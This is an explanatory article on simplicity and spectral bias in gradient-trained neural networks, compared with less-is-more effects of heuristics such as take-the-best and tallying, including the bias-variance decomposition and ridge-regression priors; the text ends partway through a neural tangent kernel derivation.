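# Simplicity bias and spectral bias of gradient descent, compared with the less-is-more effect

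## What simplicity bias and less-is-more mean

Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained neural networks to use simple functions or features where more complex ones would fit the data as well or better. A less-is-more effect, a term from the psychology of judgement, is a case in which using less information or computation gives more accurate predictions, even if using more would take no extra time or effort. Machine-learning researchers study simplicity bias to understand why very large networks predict well and why they sometimes fail. Psychologists found less-is-more effects by comparing rules of thumb with standard statistical methods. In both cases, a learner (any procedure that turns examples into predictions) leaves something out, and the two fields use some of the same statistics to explain when that helps.

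### Networks, loss and gradient descent

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. An input such as a photograph enters as a list of numbers. Each unit in the first layer multiplies those numbers by its weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the sum. The outputs feed the next layer, and the last layer gives the prediction. The fixed function is often the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

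Training needs a measure of how wrong the network is, the loss. For P training examples with inputs x₁ … x_P and correct answers y₁ … y_P, a common loss is the average squared error:

L(θ) = (1/P) Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ; θ))²

Here θ stands for all the weights together. Gradient descent starts from random weights, works out how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and moves them all a small step downhill:

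θ_new = θ_old − η · ∂L/∂θ

The learning rate η sets the size of each step. Training repeats the step many thousands of times. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each step from a random batch of examples.

This recipe includes no explicit preference for simplicity. A large network can usually fit its training examples in countless ways, and every perfect fit has the same loss. The inductive bias is whatever determines the choice between them. Gordon and desJardins quote the computer scientist Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition of bias as any basis for choosing one generalization over another "other than strict consistency with ...".

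Inductive bias can come from unexpected parts of the training procedure. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (Das, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that trained a nine-layer network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and changed only the size of the random starting weights. With SGD at a low learning rate, every version got more than 99.5% of the training images right, but accuracy on new images fell from 85.0% with the smallest starting weights to 58.6% with the largest. A well-tuned training recipe removed the difference. The inductive bias therefore depends on the whole procedure, and the fit to the training data can show very little about it.

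### Overfitting and the three parts of error

A learner overfits when it picks up chance patterns in its training sample and so predicts new cases worse. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, illustrate this with London's mean daily temperatures in 2000. They drew random samples of 30 days and fitted polynomials of the form w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² + …, where the degree is the highest power of x. Higher-degree polynomials fitted the sampled days more closely. As the degree increased, the error on days outside the sample first fell and then rose, and it was lowest at degree 4.

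To see why, suppose the true pattern is h(x). Draw many samples of the same size, fit a curve to each, and average the curves; the average is ȳ(x). The expected prediction error then splits into three parts:

total error = (bias)² + variance + noise

Bias is the gap between h(x) and ȳ(x), the error that remains however many samples one averages over. Variance is the average squared distance of the individual curves from ȳ(x), so it measures how much the fitted curve depends on the sample. Noise is the randomness in the observations, which no method can predict. The expected squared error is the sum of the squared bias, the variance and the noise variance, because the individual curves' deviations from ȳ(x) average to zero and the noise in a new observation is independent of the curve already fitted.

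"Bias" in this formula means the gap between the average prediction and the truth, whereas inductive bias is a preference for some solutions over others. A strong preference for straight lines produces no statistical bias if the true relationship is a straight line.

Nobody knows the true pattern behind London's weather, so Gigerenzer and Brighton also invented a location whose temperature follows a cubic curve (degree 3) and drew 30 noisy observations from it. Curves of degree 1 and 2 cannot take the shape of the cubic, so they are biased. Curves of degree 3 and above include the cubic as a special case, so they are unbiased. Degree 3 predicted best, as expected, but the biased degree-2 curve predicted better than the unbiased degree-10 curve. A degree-10 polynomial has eleven coefficients to estimate from 30 noisy points, so the fitted curve changes a lot from one sample to another, while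 the degree-2 curve has a modest error that stays roughly the same.

This ranking depends on the sample size. With thousands of observations, the degree-10 curve would be close to the cubic, while the degree-2 curve would be as wrong as before.

Many neural networks have more weights than training examples and still predict well, which challenges the traditional lesson to keep models small. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) describes "double descent", a pattern researchers have observed in which a model's error on new data falls as the model grows, then rises, and may fall again once the model is large enough to fit every training example.

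Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, gets similar behaviour out of an ordinary polynomial. Take one of degree 15 and add a penalty to its loss:

loss = misfit to the data + Σ γʲ wⱼ², with γ > 1

Each higher power of x is now penalized more than the one below it, so the curve uses high powers only where they are needed to fit the data. Wilson compared it with a degree-2 polynomial and an unpenalized degree-15 polynomial on three problems of different complexity. The penalized curve did as well as the others or better at every training size. Wilson therefore calls the bias–variance "trade-off" a misnomer, since a model can keep both low. On this account, the problem with the degree-10 curve was its lack of preference among its eleven coefficients, not their number. Wilson calls such a preference a soft inductive bias and argues that large networks have one towards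 simple functions.

The penalty is still based on a guess about the target, though, and it would do badly on a small sample if the target were made mostly of high powers.

### Less is more, compared with what?

Gigerenzer and Brighton define a less-is-more effect as the existence of a point beyond which more information or computation makes predictions worse, however little effort that takes. This is a stronger claim than the usual defence of rules of thumb, which is that they save a lot of effort for a small loss of accuracy. Less is not always better, since a flat line would forecast London's temperatures very badly. They use "information" to mean cues (the psychologists' word for features), the weight given to each cue, and the dependencies between cues. Take-the-best, the rule they study most, chooses between two options using only the most valid cue that separates them.

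One example of the less-is-more effect comes from retail, where shops want to know which past customers are still active. Brighton and Gigerenzer (2015), in *The bias bias*, describe a test by the marketing researchers Wübben and Wangenheim, who compared a statistical model of purchase and dropout rates with a simple rule that classes anyone who has bought nothing for a set period, such as nine months, as inactive. The model learned from 40 weeks of transactions, and both methods then predicted the next 40 weeks. The rule was right for 83% of clothing customers, against the model's 75%, and for 77% of airline customers, against 74%. The two tied at 77% for music customers. Experienced managers had chosen the cut-off, so the rule drew on their knowledge.

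In *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, Parpart, Jones and Love (2018) raise a serious objection to less-is-more, concluding that discarding information is never optimal. They prove that take-the-best and the rule of counting favourable cues are equivalent to Bayesian inference with an infinitely strong prior, meaning starting assumptions that no amount of data can change. Weakening the prior gives a continuum of models that ends in ordinary regression, and the models in between perform better. Wilson's penalized polynomial is consistent with this, since a preference that data can override does at least as well as a strict prohibition.

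Both sides of the less-is-more debate accept that a simple rule can beat ordinary regression. They disagree about whether it wins because it ignores information or only because it approximates a well-chosen prior. A less-is-more result therefore always depends on the methods the rule was compared with, and it is hard to interpret without knowing how good they were. The same doubt applies to a neural network, whose preference for simple functions may fade as data accumulate or may persist regardless.

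A rule's success also depends on the problem. Gigerenzer and Brighton call a rule ecologically rational when it suits the environment it is used in. Their example is a rule for comparing two cities when you have heard of only one: pick the one you know. For the same Swiss cities, this rule correctly picks the one with more people 86% of the time, but the one farther from the town of Interlaken only 51% of the time, which is no better than chance.

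Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, similarly found that a network's preference for simplicity can suit one task and be wrong for another, even when both use the same images. The simplicity bias of a standard network comes largely from its ReLU activation functions, so they used a second training loop to redesign the activation function for each task. For sorting images of handwritten digits into ten classes, the redesigned function looked much like the standard ones and improved performance by almost nothing. When networks instead had to output the digit's value as a number, standard networks did worse, and the redesigned functions clearly helped. These functions were more irregular and let the network represent more complex patterns. On 16 datasets of spreadsheet-like records, standard networks generally performed worse than decision trees, and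 redesigned functions closed the gap.

### Meanings of "simple"

All of this leaves open what counts as simple, and the network literature has no single answer. Das and colleagues speak of "several inequivalent notions". The main ones are these:

- Low frequency. Any reasonable function is a sum of waves, and a simple one consists mostly of slow waves. Spectral bias is simplicity bias in this sense.
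- Few linear pieces. A ReLU network computes a function made of flat pieces that meet at kinks, like a folded sheet of paper. Fewer folds, simpler function.
- Low rank. A network without ReLUs or anything like them amounts to one big matrix. Its rank is the number of independent directions in the input that affect the output.
- Short description. A function is simple if a short computer program can produce it. Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program in general, so researchers estimate it, often with the methods that compress files.

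Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, treat both rank and kinks as counts of the units that the network effectively uses. For frequency, *A Function-Space Approach to the Statistical Mechanics of Learning Dynamics* (2026) argues for measuring smoothness relative to the data instead of against one fixed set of waves.

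Some measures of simplicity disagree with each other. The wave sin(1000x) takes ten characters to write, but it has a high frequency, and a ReLU network would need many linear pieces to approximate it. A straight line whose slope is a random number with a million digits is as smooth as a function can be, but its description is very long.

The standard example is the parity function, which multiplies together all the bits in a string, each +1 or −1. Its formula fits on one line, but *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks* (2021) points out that it has the highest possible sensitivity, because flipping any single bit flips the answer. A learner that ignores even one bit of a random string can do no better than chance, so no function is less suited to less-is-more.

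The measures agree better on typical functions. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) reports a significant correlation between sensitivity and other measures across 200,000 samples of randomly weighted networks, and *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) also describes good agreement for functions on bits. But experimenters build their tasks by hand and rarely pick typical functions, so the choice of measure can determine which solution counts as the simple one.

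### Three questions to put to each case

The degree-2 curve leaves out the higher powers of x, and the shopkeeper's rule leaves out nearly all of the purchase history. It is less obvious what a network ignores, because it takes in every pixel and does the same arithmetic whichever features it relies on. Ignoring a feature therefore saves no computation. A network ignores a feature in the sense that changing the feature doesn't change its outputs, which an experimenter can test.

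Testing whether ignoring information improves prediction on new data of the same kind requires a comparison with a learner that uses more of it. Evidence that networks prefer simple features is not enough, because that preference might have no effect on accuracy or might lower it. For example, *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes networks that relied only on the simplest feature when every other feature predicted perfectly too, so ignoring the others could not improve accuracy.

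The split into bias, variance and noise averages over samples from one unchanging source, so it cannot show whether the benefit survives distribution shift, a change between the training data and the data the model is used on. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that sorts photographs into water birds and land birds. Water birds mostly appear in front of water, so a network can score well by using the background as a shortcut, but it then fails when a water bird stands on land. The paper adds that the unreliable feature is sometimes the complicated one, such as a faint signature of where the picture comes from, and then a preference for simplicity keeps the network from relying on it.

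Gigerenzer and Brighton argue that simple rules suit a world where the future may change in unforeseen ways. They cite a comparison of 14 sophisticated investment models with the rule of splitting money equally among all the funds. Each model repeatedly estimated its settings from ten years of stock data and predicted the following month. The equal split ranked first of the 15 on one measure of risk-adjusted return and fifth on another. This is decent evidence for a rule that estimates nothing, because it has no estimates that could become outdated. But take-the-best learns from past data which cue is most valid. If that cue stops working but still separates the options, the rule never uses the other cues.

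## Take-the-best against regression and neural networks

Take-the-best answers one kind of question: which of two options has more of something. Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, introduced it with the question of whether Hamburg or Cologne has more inhabitants. Someone who doesn't know the answer may still know a few yes-or-no facts about each city, such as whether it has a football team in the top division, and large cities have such teams more often than small ones. The rule turns these cues into an answer in three steps:

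1. Search: go through the cues one at a time, starting with the most valid.
2. Stop: end the search at the first cue on which the two options differ.
3. Decide: choose the option that this cue favours. If no cue separates the options, guess.

The 1996 version first applies the rule of picking the only city you have heard of, which the tests below leave out.

The validity of a cue is the share of correct answers it gives when used alone:

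v = R / (R + W)

A cue's validity is R/(R + W), where R is the number of training pairs in which the cue pointed to the right option and W is the number in which it pointed to the wrong one. Pairs in which both options have the same cue value are left out. In a small example from Parpart and colleagues, a cue is right in three of five comparisons, wrong in one, and has the same value for both options in the other, so its validity is 3/4. If a cue's validity is below one half, it points the wrong way more often than the right way, and take-the-best reads it in reverse.

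A cue can be highly valid but rarely useful. A cue that holds for only one of 83 cities distinguishes the cities in just 82 of the 3,403 possible pairs, even if it is right every time.

Here is one comparison, with invented values:

| Cue | Validity | City A | City B |
|---|---|---|---|
| State capital | 0.90 | no | no |
| Top-division football team | 0.85 | yes | no |
| Airport | 0.75 | no | yes |
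| University | 0.70 | no | yes |

Neither city is a state capital, so the search continues. City A has a football team and City B doesn't, so take-the-best chooses City A without using the airport or university cues.

Tallying, the other simple rule in these tests, counts the cues in favour of each option and gives them all equal weight. City B wins by two cues to one. To use tallying, you need to know which way each cue points, but not how good the cue is.

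Linear regression gives each cue its own weight, choosing the weights that best fit the training data. The weights also account for overlap between cues. If nearly every city with an airport also has a university, knowing both facts adds little to knowing one, and the weights reflect that. Regression could choose either city, depending on the weights.

On yes-or-no cues, take-the-best, tallying and regression are all weighted sums. With four cues, weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1 reproduce take-the-best exactly, because each weight is larger than the sum of all later ones. If City A has only the second cue and City B has only the third and fourth, City A wins by 4 points to 3. Weights of 1, 1, 1 and 1 give tallying. Regression can therefore represent both simple rules, and so can a neural network. If either predicts less accurately than one of these rules, the reason must be the weights it learned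 from the sample.

### Twenty data sets

In the 1970s, before take-the-best existed, the psychologist Robyn Dawes and others found that models with equal weights (tallying) predicted almost as well as regression and sometimes better. Gigerenzer and Brighton recall that distinguished colleagues told Dawes at conferences that the results were impossible. They also note that the early tests evaluated regression, but not tallying, on cases outside its training data.

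Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein corrected this in 1999. They collected 20 data sets, ten of them from a regression textbook, then fitted every method to one part of the data and tested its predictions on the rest. The questions included which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate, which house sold for more and which mammal slept longer. The data sets had 11 to 395 objects and 3 to 18 cues.

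Regression fitted the training data best, but take-the-best and tallying both predicted new data more accurately, averaged over the 20 sets. Take-the-best looked up 2.4 cues per decision on average, compared with 7.7 for regression and tallying. Gigerenzer and Brighton write that when they asked audiences to guess the outcome, experienced decision theorists expected take-the-best to do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression, and nobody guessed that it would do better.

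The 2.4 figure includes only the cues that the rule consults once it has ranked them all. To rank them, it must first score every cue on the training pairs, so it uses fewer cues when making a decision but not during learning.

The data also suited simple rules because Czerlinski and colleagues had converted each measurement into a yes-or-no cue by splitting it at the median, so a house had either a large living space or a small one. Regression can use exact measurements, but it had none in this test. The result is a less-is-more effect among methods limited to coarse cues, and it leaves open whether take-the-best would beat a regression on the original numbers.

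### The contest over German cities

In *Fast, frugal, and rational*, Chater, Oaksford and colleagues (2003) compared take-the-best with a neural network and other methods that, unlike regression, can learn patterns more complicated than weighted sums. They used the 83 German cities and nine cues from the original work on take-the-best. They described each pair of cities with one number per cue, which was +1 if only the first city had the property, −1 if only the second did, and 0 if both or neither did.

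Their network had nine inputs, one layer of two hidden units between the inputs and the output, and one output. Its 20 connections make it tiny by today's standards. They trained it with 100 passes through the training pairs, using backpropagation, the usual method for computing the gradient in a layered network. They kept the first settings they tried and report that other settings made little difference. The remaining competitors were two methods that compare a new pair with stored examples, and C4.5, a program that builds decision trees.

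Take-the-best predicted best with little training data and almost as well as the other methods with a lot. Gigerenzer and Brighton found that it beat or matched every competitor when trained on up to about 40% of the data. Chater and colleagues called its performance impressive but concluded that the methods scored too similarly for the task to provide much evidence about which one people use.

However, the test was flawed because Chater and colleagues trained each method on some of the 6,806 ordered pairs and then tested it on all of them. With 80% of the pairs in training, at least 80% of the test questions were repeats. Many of the others were training pairs in reverse order, because the set contained both Hamburg–Cologne and Cologne–Hamburg. This favors methods that memorize their training data, and the advantage grows with the size of the training set.

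Brighton reanalysed the contest in 2006, testing every method only on data outside the training set. Gigerenzer and Brighton report that take-the-best then beat all its rivals at every sample size, and that this result was typical across the 20 data sets. Brighton and Gigerenzer later ran a similar comparison. They trained each method on pairs from a random sample of cities, tested it on pairs of the remaining cities, and repeated this 5,000 times for each sample size. At nearly all sample sizes, take-the-best outperformed logistic regression (regression for yes-or-no outcomes), decision trees, a nearest-neighbour method, a support vector machine and a neural network.

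These are good results for take-the-best, but they are weaker evidence about neural networks than they seem, because the networks plotted in the two papers have no hidden layer. Gigerenzer and Brighton describe theirs as essentially logistic regression. The plots don't include Chater's network with hidden units, so we can't tell from them how it would have done in a fair test.

Ridge regression, which is ordinary regression with a penalty on large weights, is also missing from the plots. Chater and colleagues mention in a footnote that Persson and Juslin had compared it with take-the-best on the same city task in 1999. Ridge regression beat take-the-best on small amounts of data, where take-the-best is supposed to be strongest.

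### Why a better fit can predict worse

One of the rivals in these contests, "greedy" take-the-best, differs from take-the-best only in how it ranks the cues. After choosing the first cue, it recalculates the validity of the others using only the pairs that the first cue leaves undecided. It then picks the cue with the highest validity and repeats the process on the remaining undecided pairs. This is called ordering by conditional validity, and it takes account of dependencies between cues.

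If football teams and airports are mostly in the same cities, the airport cue may have a high validity overall but be useless for the pairs that the football cue can't decide. The greedy version of take-the-best accounts for this overlap and provably fits the training data better. On the German cities, however, it predicted worse than ordinary take-the-best, and its accuracy fell to about the level of the more complex methods.

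Brighton and Gigerenzer argue that the gap must come from how the two versions choose a rule from the sample, not from model complexity. Both versions learn an order of cues and a direction for each, so they have the same number of parameters and can express the same rules.

The greedy version can go wrong because it ranks each successive cue on fewer pairs. Ten cities make 45 pairs. If three of the ten have a football team, that cue separates 3 × 7 = 21 pairs and leaves 24 for ranking the second cue. If the second cue separates half of those, only 12 remain for ranking the third. Ordinary take-the-best scores every cue on all 45 pairs. Testing a cue only on the pairs still undecided is more relevant, but the shrinking data mean that the greedy version's cue order can change a great deal from one sample to the next, which gives it more variance.

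Gigerenzer and Brighton checked this by splitting the error of take-the-best and its greedy version into bias and variance in two artificial environments where they knew the true pattern. In the first, every cue correlated with the answer as strongly as possible, but some cues separated more pairs than others, and take-the-best had lower error. In the second, the cues were uncorrelated and their importance fell steeply, much like the weights 8, 4, 2 and 1, and the greedy version had lower error. Take-the-best had no bias in either environment, and variance accounted for almost all of the difference in both.

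The second result arises because recalculating validity can reduce variance as well as increase it, even when the cues are uncorrelated. Suppose the quantity to be predicted is a binary number and the cues are its digits. For random numbers, the first digit has a validity of 1, the second 0.75, the third 0.625 and the fourth about 0.56. In a small sample, take-the-best can easily put the third and fourth in the wrong order. To choose the third cue, the greedy version uses only pairs with the same first and second digits, and among those the third digit is always right. Gigerenzer and Brighton describe ignoring dependencies as a bet that often succeeds in natural environments but can fail even when take-the-best has no bias.

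Take-the-best also ignores every cue after the first one that separates the options. Comparing it with the greedy version doesn't test whether this helps, because both versions stop at the first such cue. A better test is a comparison with naive Bayes, a statistical method that uses all the cues but treats them as independent. Chater and colleagues cite results from Gigerenzer's own laboratory in which take-the-best did nearly as well as naive Bayes, and nearly as well as a Bayesian network, which also estimates the dependencies between cues. That is impressive with far fewer cues, but it is the usual trade of a little accuracy for less effort. The results don't support the idea that stopping early improves predictions.

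### Ignoring cues or giving them less weight

In Parpart and colleagues' simulations with 10 or 20 training pairs, take-the-best beat ordinary regression on 18 of the 20 data sets, and tallying beat it on 11. They object to the less-is-more explanation of these results. Ordinary regression has no prior, so it overfits small samples, and almost any constraint will improve it, including the extreme one of ignoring information.

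Their argument for tallying starts from ridge regression. Code the cues of each pair as +1, −1 or 0, as Chater and colleagues did, and the answer y as +1 or −1. Let X be the table of cue values for all training pairs and w the list of weights. Ridge regression chooses the weights that minimize

‖y − Xw‖² + θ‖w‖²

The first term is the squared error on the training pairs, and the second penalizes large weights. With θ = 0, this is ordinary regression.

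The penalty is equivalent to a Bayesian prior in which each weight comes from a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation η. If the noise in the answers has variance σ², then θ = σ²/η², so a small η means a strong prior and a heavy penalty.

Parpart and colleagues then assume that the direction of each cue is known in advance. Having a football team may not help predict a city's size, but it never counts as evidence that the city is small. If every cue is coded so that higher values point to a larger city, no weight can be negative, so the prior keeps only the positive half of the bell curve. They call this the half-ridge model.

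Leave the cut aside for a moment. Bayes' rule combines the full bell curve with the training data and gives a new bell-shaped distribution for the weights:

mean = (XᵀX + (σ²/η²) I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

covariance = σ² (XᵀX + (σ²/η²) I)⁻¹

I is the identity matrix. XᵀX records how often each cue separates a pair and how the cues overlap. Xᵀy has one entry for each cue, equal to R − W, the cue's right answers minus its wrong ones.

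As η approaches zero, σ²/η² grows until XᵀX no longer matters, and the formulas become

mean ≈ (η²/σ²) Xᵀy

covariance ≈ η² I

The mean shrinks in proportion to η², but the standard deviation shrinks only in proportion to η. Dividing every weight by η changes no decision, because the same option still has the higher total. The rescaled weights have a mean of (η/σ²) Xᵀy, which goes to zero, and a standard deviation that goes to 1, so the influence of the training data vanishes.

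Finally, cutting off the negative half leaves every cue with the right half of the same standard bell curve, whose average is √(2/π), or about 0.80. All the weights are therefore equal, as they are in tallying.

Suppose two cues each separate ten training pairs, with no pair separated by both. The first cue is right on nine of its pairs and the second on six, and σ = 1. With a very weak prior, the half-ridge model gives the first cue about 2.4 times the weight of the second. The ratio falls to 1.3 at η = 0.1 and to 1.03 at η = 0.01. The evidence that the first cue is better is the same in all three cases, but a stronger prior reduces its effect on the weights.

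This result requires the known directions. Without the cut, the average weights would stay proportional to R − W however strong the prior became, so the better cue would still have the larger weight.

Take-the-best needs a different and rather artificial construction. Parpart and colleagues make one copy of the answer for each cue and predict every copy from all the cues. They penalize only the "cross-weights", those that connect a cue to another cue's copy. With no penalty, every copy gives the ordinary regression prediction. With an infinite penalty the cross-weights vanish, and each cue predicts its own copy alone, with weight

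(R − W) / (R + W) = 2v − 1

A cue with validity 3/4 gets a weight of 1/2. The model then follows whichever copy gives the strongest prediction. That prediction comes from the most valid cue that separates the options, so the model makes the same choice as take-the-best. The prior is infinitely strong only about the relations between cues, and the model still learns the validities from data.

Parpart and colleagues used the same 20 data sets to test prior strengths between the extremes. They trained the half-ridge model on 10, 20 or 115 pairs (two of the sets were too small for 115), with 21 prior strengths and 1,000 random splits for each. An intermediate prior beat tallying on all 20 sets at every training size. They report that intermediate priors also gave the best results for the take-the-best model, although in their appendix they say only that the peak was "usually" in the middle.

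Another result from the half-ridge test is equally strong evidence against the idea that ignoring weights helps. Tallying also lost to the weak-prior end of the range, which is ordinary regression with weights constrained to have the right signs. Parpart and colleagues explain that regression could then no longer get the direction of a cue wrong. So a good part of tallying's advantage over ordinary regression seems to come from regression's sign errors, which a little background knowledge would prevent.

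The paper finds the best prior strength, η, by plotting accuracy on the test pairs. A forecaster would have to choose η before seeing those results, and could choose badly. The peak stayed in roughly the same place at different training sizes, which makes the choice easier, but the paper compares tallying with the best prior, not with a procedure for finding it. The cue directions also came from the full data sets, including the test pairs. This helped every version of the half-ridge model equally, including tallying, so it doesn't explain the result.

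Parpart and colleagues also show that a simple rule can quickly lose its advantage as training data grows. They compared take-the-best with ordinary regression on house prices, using ten cues such as the number of bedrooms and garage spaces. Take-the-best was more accurate with 20 training pairs, but regression was more accurate with 100. The 22 houses form only 231 possible pairs, so the larger sample covered 43% of them. The conditions looked favourable to take-the-best, since the two best cues had validities of 1.00 and 0.99 in the sample the paper lists.

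The sampling method affects these comparisons. If pairs are drawn at random, the test contains new pairs of houses already seen in training. When Parpart and colleagues instead drew whole objects and trained on the pairs among them, all the methods did a few percentage points worse, and those close to ordinary regression lost the most. The simple rules still beat ordinary regression on the same data sets. Brighton and Gigerenzer also held out whole cities, and take-the-best kept its lead at nearly all sample sizes. The reversal seen on house prices at 100 examples therefore does not hold in general.

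The two sides' positions are closer than their slogans. In 2009, Gigerenzer and Brighton had already cited ridge regression as another biased method that often beats unbiased ones by reducing variance. Parpart and colleagues claim only that a Bayesian model makes the best use of all the data if it is correctly specified, meaning that its assumptions match the world.

Researchers who study heuristics doubt that this condition often holds. In *Studies in Ecological Rationality*, Hertwig, Leuker and colleagues (2022) write that the assumptions of Bayesian decision models need not hold in natural environments and seem to owe more to mathematical convenience. They expect simple rules to do better, relative to complex ones, as uncertainty increases. They list environmental properties that affect how well simple rules perform, including the sample size, the overlap between cues and how steeply the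 cues fall off in importance. Their summary of the record is more cautious than the phrase "less is more" suggests, as they write that using less information can still bring surprisingly high levels of success.

A moderate version of the half-ridge prior beat the extreme version, tallying, 20 times out of 20, even though the prior is crude and assumes the same bell curve for every cue in every data set. Doubts about Bayesian assumptions are reasonable, but they don't support tallying here. On this evidence, simple rules succeed because they limit how much a small sample can change them, and a softer limit usually works better.

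### When conditions change after training

All these tests draw the training and test cases from the same source. The strongest recent claim for simple models is about cases where the source changes. In *Epistemic Compression*, Lukas (2026) argues that complex models suit stable problems such as protein folding, while medicine, finance and policy call for models built to ignore most of the detail. Lukas tests this on intensive-care records and loans.

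The medical data cover 68,546 adult stays in intensive care between 2008 and 2019. Lukas trained two models on the stays up to 2014 to predict which patients would die in hospital. One was a logistic regression on nine features chosen with medical knowledge, such as age, heart rate and blood pressure. The other was a neural network with two hidden layers, which used all the available numeric features. Lukas then applied both, without retraining, to stays from 2015–2016, when the hospital was changing its system of diagnosis codes, and from 2017–2019.

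The score is the AUROC, the probability that a model predicts a higher risk for a randomly chosen patient who died than for a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

| Model | 2008–2014 (training) | Worst later period | 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.954 | 0.740 | 0.760 |
| Logistic regression | 0.733 | 0.716 | 0.739 |

The network's score fell by 0.194 between the first period and the last, while the regression's rose by 0.006. Lukas counts this as a win for the regression, because the paper's rule for changing environments is that the model with the smaller drop wins. But the network still predicted better after the change, scoring 0.760 against the regression's 0.739 in the last period. Its worst result was also better than the regression's worst. A hospital choosing between the two in 2017 would have ranked its patients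 more accurately with the network.

The size of the drop is also hard to interpret. The network scored 0.954 on the records it learned from, so some of the fall to 0.760 may be overfitting, which would have appeared on new patients from 2014 too. Separating overfitting from the effect of changing conditions would require a score on held-out patients from the training years, which Lukas doesn't report. The two models also received different inputs, so the comparison can't show whether the regression was steady because it was simple or because someone had picked nine reliable features for it.

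The loans make a better case because the simple model did predict better after the change. Lukas trained several models on 75,088 loans from 2011–2012 and tested them on 668,651 loans from 2015–2016. The score of a transformer (a type of neural network, here adapted for tabular data) fell from 0.720 to 0.681. A logistic regression on eight features improved by 0.020, and since its lowest score in any period was 0.674, it must have reached at least 0.694. The margin was small, and the regression had been behind on the training data.

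Lukas also collects 15 published or new comparisons and reports that an index of a problem's instability correctly predicts the winning type of model in 13 of them. The scoring is inconsistent. Among the ten problems that the index classes as unstable, the simple model scores better under changed conditions in six, ties in one, and loses in three. Lukas counts one of those three losses, to the intensive-care network (a worst score of 0.716 against the network's 0.740), as a win for simplicity, but counts another, on predicting psychiatric deterioration (0.71 against 0.73), as a win for complexity. Six out of ten is a respectable result for simple models, but much weaker than the eight out of ten that the paper reports.

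Lukas recommends a more sensible test for practical use, which is to train a simple and a complex model on the same data, compare their scores under changed conditions, and adopt the complex one only if it is clearly better. The intensive-care network leads by 0.021, but to pass this test it would have to keep that lead over a regression given the same inputs.

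## Fitting a sum of waves: low frequencies first

The contests over cities and hospital patients compared finished models, which hides the order in which a network learns things. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2019), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, watched that order directly. They trained networks on a sum of ten sine waves:

target(z) = Σ Aᵢ sin(2πkᵢz + φᵢ), with kᵢ = 5, 10, 15, …, 50

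The input z runs from 0 to 1, so the frequency k is the number of full cycles in that range. Each wave has an amplitude Aᵢ and a random phase φᵢ. The training data were the target's values at 200 equally spaced points, so the highest-frequency wave had only four points per cycle. The network had six layers of 256 ReLU units. Training ran for 80,000 steps, each using all 200 points, with Adam, a version of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight.

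Every 100 steps, Rahaman and colleagues computed each wave's amplitude in the network's output as a share of its amplitude in the target. They averaged the results over ten sets of phases. The network fitted the lowest frequencies first, then progressively higher ones.

The network learned the slow waves first even when the amplitudes rose steadily from 0.1 for the slowest wave to 1 for the fastest. Ignoring the fastest wave then added 100 times as much squared error as ignoring the slowest, so the result counts against the explanation that gradient descent starts with whatever reduces the loss most. *Spectral methods* (2026) credits a second group with finding the same tendency at the same time, under the name "F-Principle".

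Rahaman and colleagues also shifted all the weights of trained networks by a small random amount, averaging the results over 100 random directions. The high frequencies in the output deteriorated much more than the low ones. Producing a high-frequency wave seems to require many weights to be finely adjusted to one another, so only a small region of the possible weights can produce one.

Their own explanation starts from the straight pieces that make up a ReLU network's output. The steeper and more numerous the pieces, the more high-frequency content the output can have. Steep pieces need large weights, and weights grow only gradually in training. Consistent with this, the weights grew as the network fitted the faster waves, and capping their size kept networks from learning high frequencies at all. Adding layers helped networks fit high frequencies much more than widening the layers did.

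The wave experiment shows that gradient descent fits low frequencies first, but it can't show that this order helps, because Rahaman and colleagues measured the network's output only at the 200 points they trained it on.

### Noise that the network learns late

For a test of prediction, they turned to MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. The network had to output 0 for one digit and 1 for another, but they added a wave to these training targets:

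noisy target = true target + β sin(k‖x‖)

Here ‖x‖ is the length of the vector of pixel values, β is the size of the noise and k is its frequency. They then measured the error on separate images with clean targets.

With high-frequency noise, the error on the clean images fell early in training, then rose as the network began to fit the noise. Making the noise larger barely affected the lowest error. Low-frequency noise did affect it, because the network learned that noise along with the digits.

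A follow-up experiment located the dip more precisely. Ordinary frequencies are impractical to measure in a space of 784 pixels, so Rahaman and colleagues used a set of patterns over the images that behave like waves of increasing frequency. The error was lowest around the 200th step, when the network matched the true target but had not yet learned most of the high-frequency noise. This experiment compared the network's output with the clean targets only on the training images, so it shows that the network separated signal from noise. The evidence that the benefit extends to new images comes from the first experiment.

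Training past the dip makes predictions worse, so this is a less-is-more effect in Gigerenzer and Brighton's sense. But the effect depends on the noise, which the experimenters chose.

### The neural tangent kernel

A short derivation explains the order of learning. Let rⱼ = f(xⱼ) − yⱼ be the network's error on training example j. If the steps are very small, gradient descent on the squared error changes each weight θₚ at the rate

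dθₚ/dt = −Σⱼ rⱼ · ∂f(xⱼ)/∂θₚ

where t is training time, the number of steps multiplied by their size. (A constant factor only changes the unit of time.) Changing the weights changes the output at every input, including those whose errors did not prompt the change. Adding up the effects of all the weights gives

df(xᵢ)/dt = −Σⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ) rⱼ

K(x, x′) = Σₚ ∂f(x)/∂θₚ · ∂f(x′)/∂θₚ

K is the neural tangent kernel. It measures how strongly correcting an error at x′ moves the output at x.

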